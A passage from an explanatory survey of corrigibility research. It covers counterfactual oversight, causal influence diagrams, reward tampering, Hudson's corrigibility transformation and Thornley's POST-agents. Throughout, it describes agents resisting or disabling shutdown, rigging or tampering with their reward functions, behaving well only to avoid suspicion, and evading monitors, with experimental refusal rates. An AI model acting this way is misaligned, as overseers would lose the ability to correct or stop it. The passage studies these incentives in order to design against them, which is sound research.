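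| Recommender, trained on the learned user model | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for engagement only | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| Also rewarded for suiting users' initial and counterfactual preferences | 4.41 | 4.43 |

The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the manipulative one look mildly beneficial. The test was also favourable, because the researchers assumed they knew how users choose items given their preferences and used simulated users, who are less complicated than real ones.

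Another approach is to make the counterfactual happen in some randomly chosen cases. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano proposes that people label a random subset of cases and train the system on those, choosing each case only after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently in the cases used for training. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* applies this to a system that makes predictions. In the chosen episodes, nobody sees the prediction before the outcome is known, so the system can't score well by predicting a fall in a company's shares and thereby causing it. A commenter points out that this can fail if several groups run such systems with separate random draws. When one group hides its prediction, the others' predictions are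 still public, and the systems could learn manipulative predictions from one another.

For reward learning, the designers could have the agent follow the default policy on randomly chosen days and record the feedback. This would show how people respond to the default policy on average, but the formula requires knowing what this mother would have said today to a child who has already asked the father, unless the agent's other evidence settles it.

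An agent with a good estimate of its reward function may still treat people badly to improve that estimate. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent trying to learn what its reward function would have been might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent's goal doesn't depend on what the user says under pressure, but the agent still gains if the interrogation is informative.

### Corrections the default policy would not have prompted

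Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update, because it treats the update only as evidence about what its goal would have been if it had followed a default policy. Suppose a delivery robot's default policy is to wait in the depot. On its rounds it starts leaving parcels in a stairwell, and a supervisor tells it to count those as failed deliveries. Nobody would have said this if the robot had stayed in the depot, so the robot may ignore it. If the default policy were "make ordinary deliveries", corrections to ordinary deliveries would count, but a correction to a trick the robot invented later still might not.

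In the shutdown-button case, if the default policy is to stay off and nobody presses the button while the machine is off, the agent's goal is U_N in every environment. The agent then has no incentive to cause or prevent a press, but it also keeps pursuing U_N after one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the method is no use when people want control in the actual world.

Farquhar and colleagues soften this by recalculating the default from the current state before each decision. In their example, a person is blocking the short path to an ice cream. The short path earns 10 points and the long one earns 1, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to clear the way. The modified agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short one. An agent that treated its reward function this way would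 accept any correction that had already happened and would gain nothing by seeking or avoiding the next one. It would prepare only for corrections expected under the default.

The designers may also need to correct the learning process itself. As with the shutdown button, a correction that responds to the agent's behaviour depends on its policy, so Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". They don't prove this, and the effects of different modifications could happen to cancel out, but designers can hardly count on that. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants an unriggable or uninfluenceable process must work out a great deal rigorously in advance.

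People may want to correct the default policy itself. For example, the designers may find out that the mother gives terrible advice and want the child to learn from the father instead. If the switch counts only when it would have happened under the old default policy, the child may have to ignore it. If it counts whenever the designers make it, a child who prefers the mother's answer has a reason to keep them from finding out that her advice is bad.

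Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change, even though people can change it. A child that plans this way expects to keep learning from the mother, so it gains nothing by hiding her bad advice. If counterfactual learning causes trouble, users can replace it with a process that always returns the currently installed reward function, and from then on their actual corrections take effect. The proposal's weakness, which is common to indifference methods, is that the agent has no reason to keep such changes possible.

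## Finding manipulation incentives with causal diagrams

Each repair so far has needed its own calculation or proof. A *causal influence diagram* allows a quicker check that works for many designs. It has one kind of node for the agent's decisions, one for the quantities the agent maximises, and one for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

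### Reading a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The second route is a path through the diagram:

posts → user's later opinions → clicks.

A system may have an incentive to influence anything that lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its reward. Here that includes the user's later opinions. If emotional users click more predictably, the system could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads from the decision to them, so the system can't influence them.

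The formal definition asks whether the agent's reward depends on its influence over one particular thing, X. Let U be the reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d while everything else followed from the actual decision. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, there is a d for which

E[U(X_d) | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows].

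For example, imagine showing a gardening post to a user who has the opinions a political rant would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the user's opinions are a means of getting clicks.

*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Without a path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the reward, so the two expectations are equal. If there is a path, some choice of numbers creates the incentive.

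A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, provided the diagram is right, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The household robot that could set its own switch had such a path, yet it gained nothing by rigging the switch when both tasks were worth 8 points. The test doesn't measure the strength of an incentive or cover side effects. The proof also covers only single decisions. To apply it to an agent that acts many times, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or fix the policies for later decisions in advance.

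The recommender's designers can remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing those opinions. The model must not be trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already influenced, or the incentive would return through the predictions. Farquhar and colleagues use the same test to check that their agents have no incentive to control the delicate parts of the world.

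If every path from X to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, X is useful to the agent only as a source of information. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella benefits from the forecast being accurate, not from it predicting sunshine.

### Rocks, diamonds and a user in the way

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to their grid of rocks and diamonds, where an agent can change its own reward function or avoid the user who would correct it. At each step t, the agent's reward is

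θ_diamond,t · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock,t · (rocks in the goal area).

The weights start reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Visiting the user's square swaps them, and two other squares each flip the sign of one weight. Changing a weight also changes the value of objects the agent has already delivered. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the agent earns 0 per step under either the original or the corrected weights, but 2 per step if both weights are +1.

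In the diagram, an action can affect the reward through the positions of the objects, as the user intends, or through the weights. This distinction depends on the designers having marked the weights as a reward function. In a plain list of states and rewards, flipping a weight would be just another way to earn reward.

Five designs lead to the following best policies:

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid |
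|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Reward under whatever weights apply at each step | Avoids the user, makes both weights +1, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward agent that plans around goal changes | Future reward under today's weights | Avoids the user and the flipping squares, gathers rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores goal changes | Future reward under today's weights | Neither avoids the user nor flips the weights, gathers diamonds |
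| Direct learner | Reward under the weights the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual agent | Reward under the weights a default policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction, gathers diamonds |

The standard agent has a reason to tamper unless its reward function already gives the highest reward everywhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that if an agent expects to be able to tamper in future, its best policy includes making sure that nobody switches it off or stops the tampering afterwards. Until it can tamper, the agent might behave well only to avoid suspicion. The claim concerns the best policy for an agent that understands its situation and maximises reward over the whole future. The paper accepts that a simpler agent may merely associate reward with doing what people want.

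### Judging the future by today's reward

A *current-reward agent* evaluates future states with the reward function it has now. At step k, it replaces the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps t with the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function at step t. The agent can still influence its future reward functions, but they don't appear in the new sum, and it can't influence Θ_k, which was fixed before it acted. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in a design for programs that could rewrite their own code.

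Such an agent can still undo its own work. It might carry rocks into the goal area, receive the user's correction, and then remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency*. The two current-reward designs differ in whether the agent plans for it.

An agent that plans around goal changes predicts what its later self will want. Its diagram contains the path

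action now → later reward function → later action → later state → reward by today's standard.

An agent that takes future changes to its goal into account has a reason to protect its reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general would protect theirs. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if it will always pursue its current goal, which removes the path in the causal diagram that creates this incentive. This design extends the idea behind safely interruptible agents from interruptions to changes of goal.

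Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the direct route through the user's square lets the agent deliver an object in time to earn reward for ten steps, and a detour around the user leaves only eight. Under the original weights, the agents expect:

| Route | Agent that plans around goal changes | Agent that ignores goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the user's square | −10 | **10** |
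| Around the user | **8** | 8 |

The first agent knows that after a correction it would deliver a diamond, which is worth −1 per step under the current weights, so it takes the detour to avoid the correction. The second agent expects to deliver a rock by either route, so it takes the shorter one. The user then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds instead.

This success depends partly on the layout. The agent starts next to the user, with a wall on its other side, so the direct route leads through the user's square. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

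The 2019 version of the paper distinguishes an agent that tolerates correction from one that also works to keep correction possible. For example, the second kind would repair a broken communication channel and avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to. An agent that ignores future goal changes when planning meets only the weaker standard. If the current goal is right, an agent that takes those changes into account can even be better, because it protects its reward function from accidents.

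Experiments with trained agents support the basic idea. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a grid where the agent can push around the words that define its reward, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You. The reward favours diamonds at first, but there are more rocks. A standard agent learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The current-reward agent kept separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds and used the one that matched the current reward description. It left the words alone and did much better at collecting diamonds, though it earned less reward.

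*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tests a related method on a grid where a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agent first trains without the switch. Afterwards, whenever an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. Over ten training runs, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner exploited the switch.

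However, freezing the reward estimate after the first phase worked as well as the filter on this grid and in four of the other six environments. The filter clearly helped on a grid where the agent could take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present. The agent with the frozen estimate began to exploit the reward there, but the filtered agent did not.

Neither experiment includes a user who corrects a mistaken reward. Both start from a reward that favours the right behaviour, so they show that an agent can keep a good goal but don't test whether it will give up a bad one. A filter that uses current estimates to evaluate new experiences might well discard the user's correction too. According to the study, a poor starting estimate can entrench bad preferences.

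### Three missing arrows

The claims about current-reward agents rest on up to three assumptions, each of which removes some arrows from the diagram.

- *The reward function is private.* It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- *The reward function is uninformative.* Its changes don't help the agent predict what will happen in the world. If they do, an agent that plans around goal changes may alter its reward function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.
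- *The reward is state-based.* It depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. Holtman's penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function breaks this rule. With such a penalty, even an agent that otherwise ignores goal changes would have a reason to avoid the user.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans around goal changes can have only one reason to influence its reward function: to preserve it. An agent that ignores goal changes has no reason to influence its reward function, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions. Such an agent plans as if its later self will not see any new reward function, so it can't expect to learn anything from one.

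Everitt and colleagues expect that real systems will often not fully meet these assumptions, and suggest judging the consequences case by case. The first assumption looks the hardest to guarantee, because once people know an agent's goal, they will treat the agent differently, which gives the goal an effect on the world.

### Learning what the user intended

The direct learner has no stored reward function that counts for its own sake. It maximises reward under the function the user actually intends, Θ\*, and treats corrections as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the setting of Carey's example with the sign error, works this way. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to Θ\*, so the agent can't change its goal. But its actions can affect the evidence:

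action now → user's answer → later action → later state → reward.

The user's answer affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative. This result needs its own versions of the three assumptions. For example, if the user hands over a diamond whenever they answer "diamonds", the agent has a reason to get that answer whether or not it is true. If the intended reward counts the user's praise, the agent has a reason to extract praise.

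The direct learner would visit the user even in a far corner of the grid if it knew that the user's correction was trustworthy. It would also disregard a source it knew to be untrustworthy. Visiting the user makes it more useful than an agent that merely accepts correction. But strictly speaking, the visit causes the correction signal, which a corrigible agent is not supposed to do.

Programmers can easily lose this behaviour by mistake. Suppose the agent thinks its goal is equally likely to be rocks or diamonds, and the right object is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. If the agent judges every plan by its current beliefs, either object is worth 5 points on average and visiting the user adds nothing. To value a visit correctly, the agent has to consider what it would learn and how it would then act, which gives 10 points minus any points lost by making the trip. Everitt and colleagues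 warn that the first calculation is tempting but turns the direct learner into an agent that ignores goal changes.

The counterfactual agent has a similar diagram because it also treats actual corrections only as evidence. In the grid, the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user behaves can predict the correction without visiting the user.

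Both designs therefore still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which could lead it to interrogate the user. The path test does not distinguish an interrogation from a polite question, because both follow the same path through the diagram. Interrogation could be the better plan for the agent if it is quicker or yields more detail, unless the agent already knows that the user's intended reward function heavily penalizes interrogation.

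### A model of how people answer

A direct learner needs a rule for how likely the user is to give each answer under each possible intention. It never observes the user's intention or the reward that depends on it, so it can't learn this rule from experience and the designers have to supply it. One common choice assumes that people usually act sensibly in pursuit of their goals and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe what people do once the agent has interfered with them.

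Suppose the agent can ask the user calmly, which loses it 1 point and gets the right answer 90% of the time. It can also make a sudden demand, which loses it no points but frightens the user into answering at random. Getting the right object is again worth 10 points, and the agent starts with even odds on which object is right.

| | Calm question | Sudden demand |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward if the model treats both answers as 90% reliable | 8 | **9** |
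| Actual average reward | **8** | 5 |

The agent with the wrong model makes the demand. It believes it will learn just as well as if it asked calmly, and it isn't trying to push the answer in either direction. With a correct model, it would value the demand at 5 and ask calmly instead.

A wrong model can also make the agent dismiss a good correction, because a direct learner doesn't learn from an update it considers uninformative. This helps when the user has made a mistake, but an agent with a poor model can't reliably recognise those cases.

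The counterfactual approach is meant to avoid the need for such a rule, although Everitt and colleagues' sample algorithm for it still estimates the user's intention as an intermediate step. The algorithm uses this estimate only to predict which reward function the user would have installed, and the agent can compare such predictions with the updates it sees.

### Putting two designs together

All the repairs keep the agent's future reward functions from counting directly, in one of two ways. The current-reward designs use a reward function that is already fixed when the agent acts. The direct learner and the counterfactual agent use one that the agent must infer and can't change. *Causal Machine Learning* draws the same distinction. Using the current function is simpler but leads to time-inconsistency. Inferring a function takes more computation and is harder to specify, but it lets the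 agent prepare for what it may learn. For example, an agent that knows it may soon have to gather diamonds has a reason not to destroy them while gathering rocks.

Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that combines the two by planning as if its learning process will never change. It can prepare for new information about its goal, but it has no reason to resist a change to the learning process. This protection depends on assumptions about the learning process rather than the goal. If other people respond to the learning process itself, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it.

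### Two meanings of "uninfluenceable"

Everitt and colleagues call the direct learner and the counterfactual agent uninfluenceable, a term they take from Armstrong and colleagues. They explain that this means the learning process has the same expected output whatever the agent does, but Armstrong and colleagues call that weaker condition *unriggable*.

The difference in wording does not affect the two designs. Armstrong and colleagues write that both, as defined in the 2019 version, are uninfluenceable in their own, stronger sense of the word. But anyone who uses the looser wording to check a new design could approve the chess player that swaps its goals and then loses on purpose.

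The path test would flag that agent, because a path runs from the swap through the goal to the reward. It would also flag the child whose parents' answers are independent and evenly balanced. A diagram with no path from the agent's actions to its goal matches the stronger condition, not the weaker one. The chess player's process is unriggable but still has an incentive to tamper with feedback, so Armstrong and colleagues' remark that a riggable process is "akin to" one with that incentive needs some care.

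The test is only as good as the diagram, however. In the uninfluenceable version of the chess game, a hidden fact decides which colour ought to win, and the swap changes how the coin lands. The diagram has no path from the swap to the goal, yet the agent still deliberately loses. Designers need evidence for every arrow they leave out. *Agent Incentives* points out that many of the arrows follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. The arrows that matter most for a correction signal run through people's opinions and reactions, which are harder to check.

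## Designs from 2025 and 2026 that change the objective itself

Designers can rarely block every way an agent's actions could affect its reward by changing how people react. Three recent designs leave those ways open and change how the agent scores its options, so that influencing the correction signal either doesn't raise the score or ranks below obeying.

### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

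Hudson's *corrigibility transformation*, first published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, converts almost any goal into one that accepts updates. An update is a change of goal that people send through a designated channel, and a shutdown request counts as one. The conversion has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Every action now comes in two versions. In one, the agent refuses any update that arrives during the action. In the other, it accepts.
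2. Score each action by its predicted value under refusal. This is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused any update and went on pursuing that goal. Both versions of the action get this score.
3. Remove concern for later reward. The agent picks whichever action has the highest score now, and the future matters only through the prediction inside the score.
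4. Add a small bonus, δ, to the accepting version.

If Q(a, refuse) is the predicted value of action a under refusal, the new rewards are

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse),

R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ.

The third step would not be enough without the first, because the agent would still get credit in the prediction for disabling a shutdown button. If an agent loses nothing by refusing a request, it gains nothing by accepting a loss to prevent the request.

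For example, suppose that in the grid with a shutdown tile and a disabling button, the target is worth 10 units, the detour to the button loses 1, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | **10** | 5 | 10 | **10.5** |
| Press the disabling button first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

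An agent with the original goal and no way to refuse a shutdown request would press the button, which is worth 9 instead of 5. If it could refuse, it would go straight to the target and ignore any request. Under the new goal, the best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any request. If a request then arrives, the agent shuts down and misses the target, but it has already received 10.5 for making that choice.

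The agent gets the bonus for choosing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by triggering one. If it lost 1 unit by looping back over the tile, it would score 9.5 instead of 10.5. The designers don't have to tune the bonus, because every action has an accepting version with the same bonus δ. A bonus of 0.01 therefore leads to the same route as a bonus of 100. By contrast, a fixed payoff for shutting down had to fall within a narrow range because the agent received it only after a button press.

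The new goal also gives the agent no reason to tie the button press to bad luck, as it would by building the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Refusing the press doesn't change how the coin landed, so the arm leaves the agent's predicted value at 5, and any resources used to build it would lower that value.

### What the theorem requires

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing its survival through every update sent over a designated channel would not change the agent's best actions.

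The first is that the transformation makes every *basic* goal corrigible. A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. "Deliver parcels" is basic, but "deliver parcels and never stop wanting to" is not, because it directly rewards the agent for keeping that goal.

The second part is that, until people first request an update, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal's standard as an agent that has the original goal. This part also requires that an action have the same effects whatever the agent's goal is, which isn't the case if people can read the goal and react to it. Hudson expects such reactions to favour the transformed agent, since people would rather cooperate with a machine they can correct. That seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

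The agent also has no incentive to rewrite its reward function, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the rewriting comes too late to affect that reward. The same timing removes the incentive to resist an override partway through an action. Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only goals that reward the choice itself and ignore its actual results can remove the incentive to resist.

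Like agents that receive a balancing payment, the transformed agent plans as if it will refuse every update, so it may put off a delivery past the time when it expects to be shut down. The theorem guarantees performance only until the first request, and losses from such delays can come after that.

### Five ways to train the same agent

Hudson tested the transformation against four other training set-ups on two grids. In the first grid, the agent earns 32 points for reaching a goal but has to cross two tiles, each of which tries to shut it down 90% of the time. One tile is a designated channel, which the agent should obey. The other isn't, so the agent may disable it. Each tile has its own disabling button. With both tiles active, 64 training runs per set-up gave these results:

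| Training set-up | Disabled the designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Extra 2 points for accepting shutdown | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Extra 128 points for accepting shutdown | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary reward, no ability to refuse | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3.1% | 0% | **89.1%** |

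The transformed agents accepted nearly every request they could have received. The agents that could not refuse usually disabled the tile instead, as the theory predicts.

In the third row, accepting shutdown earned 128 points, four times the reward for reaching the goal, yet the agents seldom accepted, so they had not learned which behaviour earned the most reward. All the agents started with practice runs in which they refused shutdown. The 128 points were given only when a request arrived and the agent accepted it, whereas the transformation gave its bonus of 8 for every accepting action. This row is therefore evidence that the transformed reward is easier to learn, but it is only weak evidence of how a fully trained agent would respond to a large shutdown reward.

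In the second grid, the agent earns a point for every fruit it picks. Some unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The agent should ignore the supervision and accept the update when it comes. The table gives the share of test runs in which it accepted one, for grids with different amounts of fruit:

| Training set-up | Fruit on 60% of tiles | 40% | 20% |
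|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Extra 1 point for accepting | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Extra 64 points for accepting | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary reward, no ability to refuse | 30.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | **97.7%** | **98.2%** | **95.0%** |

Here the large reward did nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful but worse when it was scarce. Hudson attributes the gap to how rarely the agent received the reward. More worryingly, the agents that could not refuse still picked unripe fruit, mostly where nobody was checking. In the grid with the most fruit, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised pieces and 5.2 unsupervised pieces.

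Hudson also found that language models prompted to pursue a transformed goal made far fewer attempts to disable or evade a monitor that could shut them down.

### Where the transformation runs out

The transformation deters prevention only if prevention has some disadvantage for the agent. If the disabling button lay on the straight path and pressing it took no effort, both actions in the example would score 10.5. If pressing it also brought a small benefit, the agent would press it. Hudson therefore asks designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. Holtman's factory agent had the same weakness, and the remedy was also to make tampering disadvantageous.

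Harmful side effects also remain. An agent can block a correction unintentionally, as a chatbot might by keeping people talking. It can also do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop. Hudson suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour and relies on the original goal to motivate the agent to keep people well informed.

The scores are only as accurate as the predictions they are based on. In the example, an agent that overestimated the value of pressing the button by more than 1 unit would press it. The predictions are also hard to learn, because they concern what happens when the agent refuses an update, and a well-trained agent rarely refuses. Hudson proposes letting some accepted updates have no effect during training, so that the agent still sees what would have happened if it had refused. Cases in which no update arrives also help, because accepting and refusing then lead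 to the same results.

The predictor may also gain accuracy by steering the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

If training fails, the agent may resist shutdown, because the method gives it a working way to refuse and relies on the new reward to keep it from doing so. Agents with an ordinary reward had the same ability and used it in 78% of runs on the first grid. But the new reward may work even on a system that doesn't plan towards goals. A reply under *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum version of the paper, points out that the transformed rewards consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour either way.

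To cover successor agents, the design is extended so that the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates. It receives a penalty, larger than anything it could gain, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible in turn. Hudson proves that this works if the designers have a list of the actions that create such agents. As a rough substitute for this list, Hudson suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss the heavy-machinery software that ignores the shutdown button, since an ordinary control program isn't trained.

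### No preference between a short run and a long one

In the theorem from Thornley's earlier paper, an agent tries to prevent a press of the shutdown button because it prefers the outcome without one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no such preference. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory's length is the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. A POST-agent can rank two ten-hour trajectories in almost any way its designers like, but it has no preference between a ten-hour trajectory and an eleven-hour one.

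Having no preference between the two histories differs from valuing them equally. If the agent valued them equally, a small improvement to the longer one would make it the better choice and give the agent a reason to stay on. A POST-agent still has no preference after the improvement, much as someone torn between two jobs may stay torn when one of them offers slightly more pay. POST sets no exchange rate between lengths, so it doesn't have to keep two values equal as a balancing reward does.

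An agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so every length has some probability whatever it does. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Someone who likes all the flavours at an ice-cream shop equally, and gets one by spinning a wheel, won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Applied to run lengths, this principle gives *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

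Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip but will probably run for a second step.

| | Total if shutdown comes after one step | Total if shutdown comes after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | **1** (90% likely) | **3** (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | **1.8** |

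An expected-utility maximiser compares the options by the last column, so it resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares them separately for each length and allows shutdown, because that yields one more paperclip in each length column.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for short runs and another for long ones. For these, Thornley derives a stronger rule from a few further conditions. The agent works out its expected utility for each possible length and adds these up, ignoring how likely its action makes each length. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 across the two lengths and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Its beliefs about its influence over how long it runs can be entirely accurate, but it behaves like someone who is sure they can't change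 when they will die. Such a person would still save money but wouldn't bother to fight death.

This can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will make another $100 at the next step if it is still running. Stealing makes shutdown before that step 99% likely, but the agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it a dollar ahead if it is shut down and a dollar ahead if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is a fair answer when the harm is as small as a $2 theft, but a poor one when people can't undo the harm.

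### Managing the news, one length at a time

The agent has to use conditional expectations to compare actions given each length, and these caused the problem with the original balancing payment. Thornley concedes that the problem returns and adapts the coin example to show it.

The agent makes $1 in each of its first two steps, then sees the result of a coin toss. After a bad result, it makes nothing at step three and shuts down at step four. After a good result, people will probably shut it down at step three, but if they don't, it makes $3 before shutting down at step four. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the result is good.

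| | Ends with $2, shutdown at step 3 | Ends with $2, shutdown at step 4 | Ends with $5, shutdown at step 4 | Average given shutdown at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 40% | 50% | 10% | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 10% | 50% | 40% | **$3.33** |

Both options give $2 if shutdown comes at step three, so the agent builds the robot. It manages the news by changing which tosses end in a late shutdown.

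Thornley expects this to matter little in practice. The agent must bind itself before it gets the news, because once it knows the result, resisting would only use up resources, so it won't resist. Binding itself also takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the two options total $4.50 and $3.33 across the two lengths, and the agent doesn't interfere with shutdown. Because a neutral agent ignores the risk of getting caught, it will choose the cheapest way to build the robot, which is probably easy to notice.

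The first reply limits the problem to agents that can leave a program or a machine running, but most useful agents can do that. The second depends on the stakes. By the same arithmetic, the agent builds the robot whenever it costs less than about 42 cents, but it would pay up to about $42 if the good result were worth $300 instead of $3. Designers again have to keep the cost of manipulation above its benefit, as with a penalty. The third reply is the most distinctive, because an agent with no reason to hide its preparations is much easier to supervise than one that conceals them.

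Length can also be evidence about the agent itself. Suppose the paperclip-maker thinks it would have to be very powerful to resist and still be running afterwards, and that it could then make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting would total 0 + 10 across the two lengths and allowing shutdown would total 1 + 3, so it resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put so little effort into resisting that, in the example, its chance of a second step rises only from 10% to 10.01%. This assumes that feeble attempts fail, which may not be true of an agent that can talk its way out of a shutdown in one sentence.

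Hudson objects that POST can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of running on after a shutdown command as a certainty. In the investment example, the agent gives up $1 now for $3 later whether the probability of early shutdown is 1% or 99.9999%. Thornley's paper contains a partial answer. Designers can scale the utilities for different run lengths so that the agent acts on any probabilities they choose, including a very low one for a long run. But training sets these scales in advance, and they don't adjust when a shutdown that looked unlikely becomes almost certain.

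Thorstad illustrates the complaint about performance by comparing a POST-agent to a tax dodger. The dodger reasons that not paying leaves them better off whether or not they go to jail, but forgets that paying keeps them out of jail. Thornley replies to arguments of this kind that the dodger goes wrong because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for running longer, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

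That defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad is concerned with what users lose. On one small grid, an ordinary agent presses a button that prolongs the episode and collects two coins. An agent trained to be neutral prolongs the episode only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. A delivery robot trained the same way would have no reason to spend a minute each morning renewing its permission to operate unless its designers gave it one. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and thinks designers should first establish how much agents would resist shutdown without the training.

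### One reward stream or five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from an impossibility result. An agent receives a single reward at each step and maximises the discounted total. Its environment has three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward;
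- catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but for which the flawed reward function still pays a positive amount.

The result is that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across every environment of this kind.

The agent's incentive to tamper depends largely on the size of the tampering reward. Suppose ordinary rewards never exceed 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. An agent that never tampers can earn at most 10 in total. An agent that tampers immediately earns nothing on that step but more than 2 on each later step, for a total of more than 18. Shutting down earns 0. The agent therefore has a strong reason to tamper and to stay on until it has done so. Even without tampering, it would rather remain in a catastrophic state that gives a small reward than shut down.

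This argument works only if the agent counts the inflated rewards. A current-reward agent ignores the new constant. An agent with Hudson's transformed goal also has a single reward, but it receives that reward before its action takes effect and ignores all later ones. The impossibility result is best read as a warning about agents that maximise whatever reward they will actually receive.

Nayebi's own solution gives the agent five objectives in order of priority:

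1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that change what could be achieved later.
5. Do the task.

In the basic version, the assistant makes one choice. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The first objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of all five objectives, with weights far enough apart that lower-priority objectives cannot outweigh higher-priority ones.

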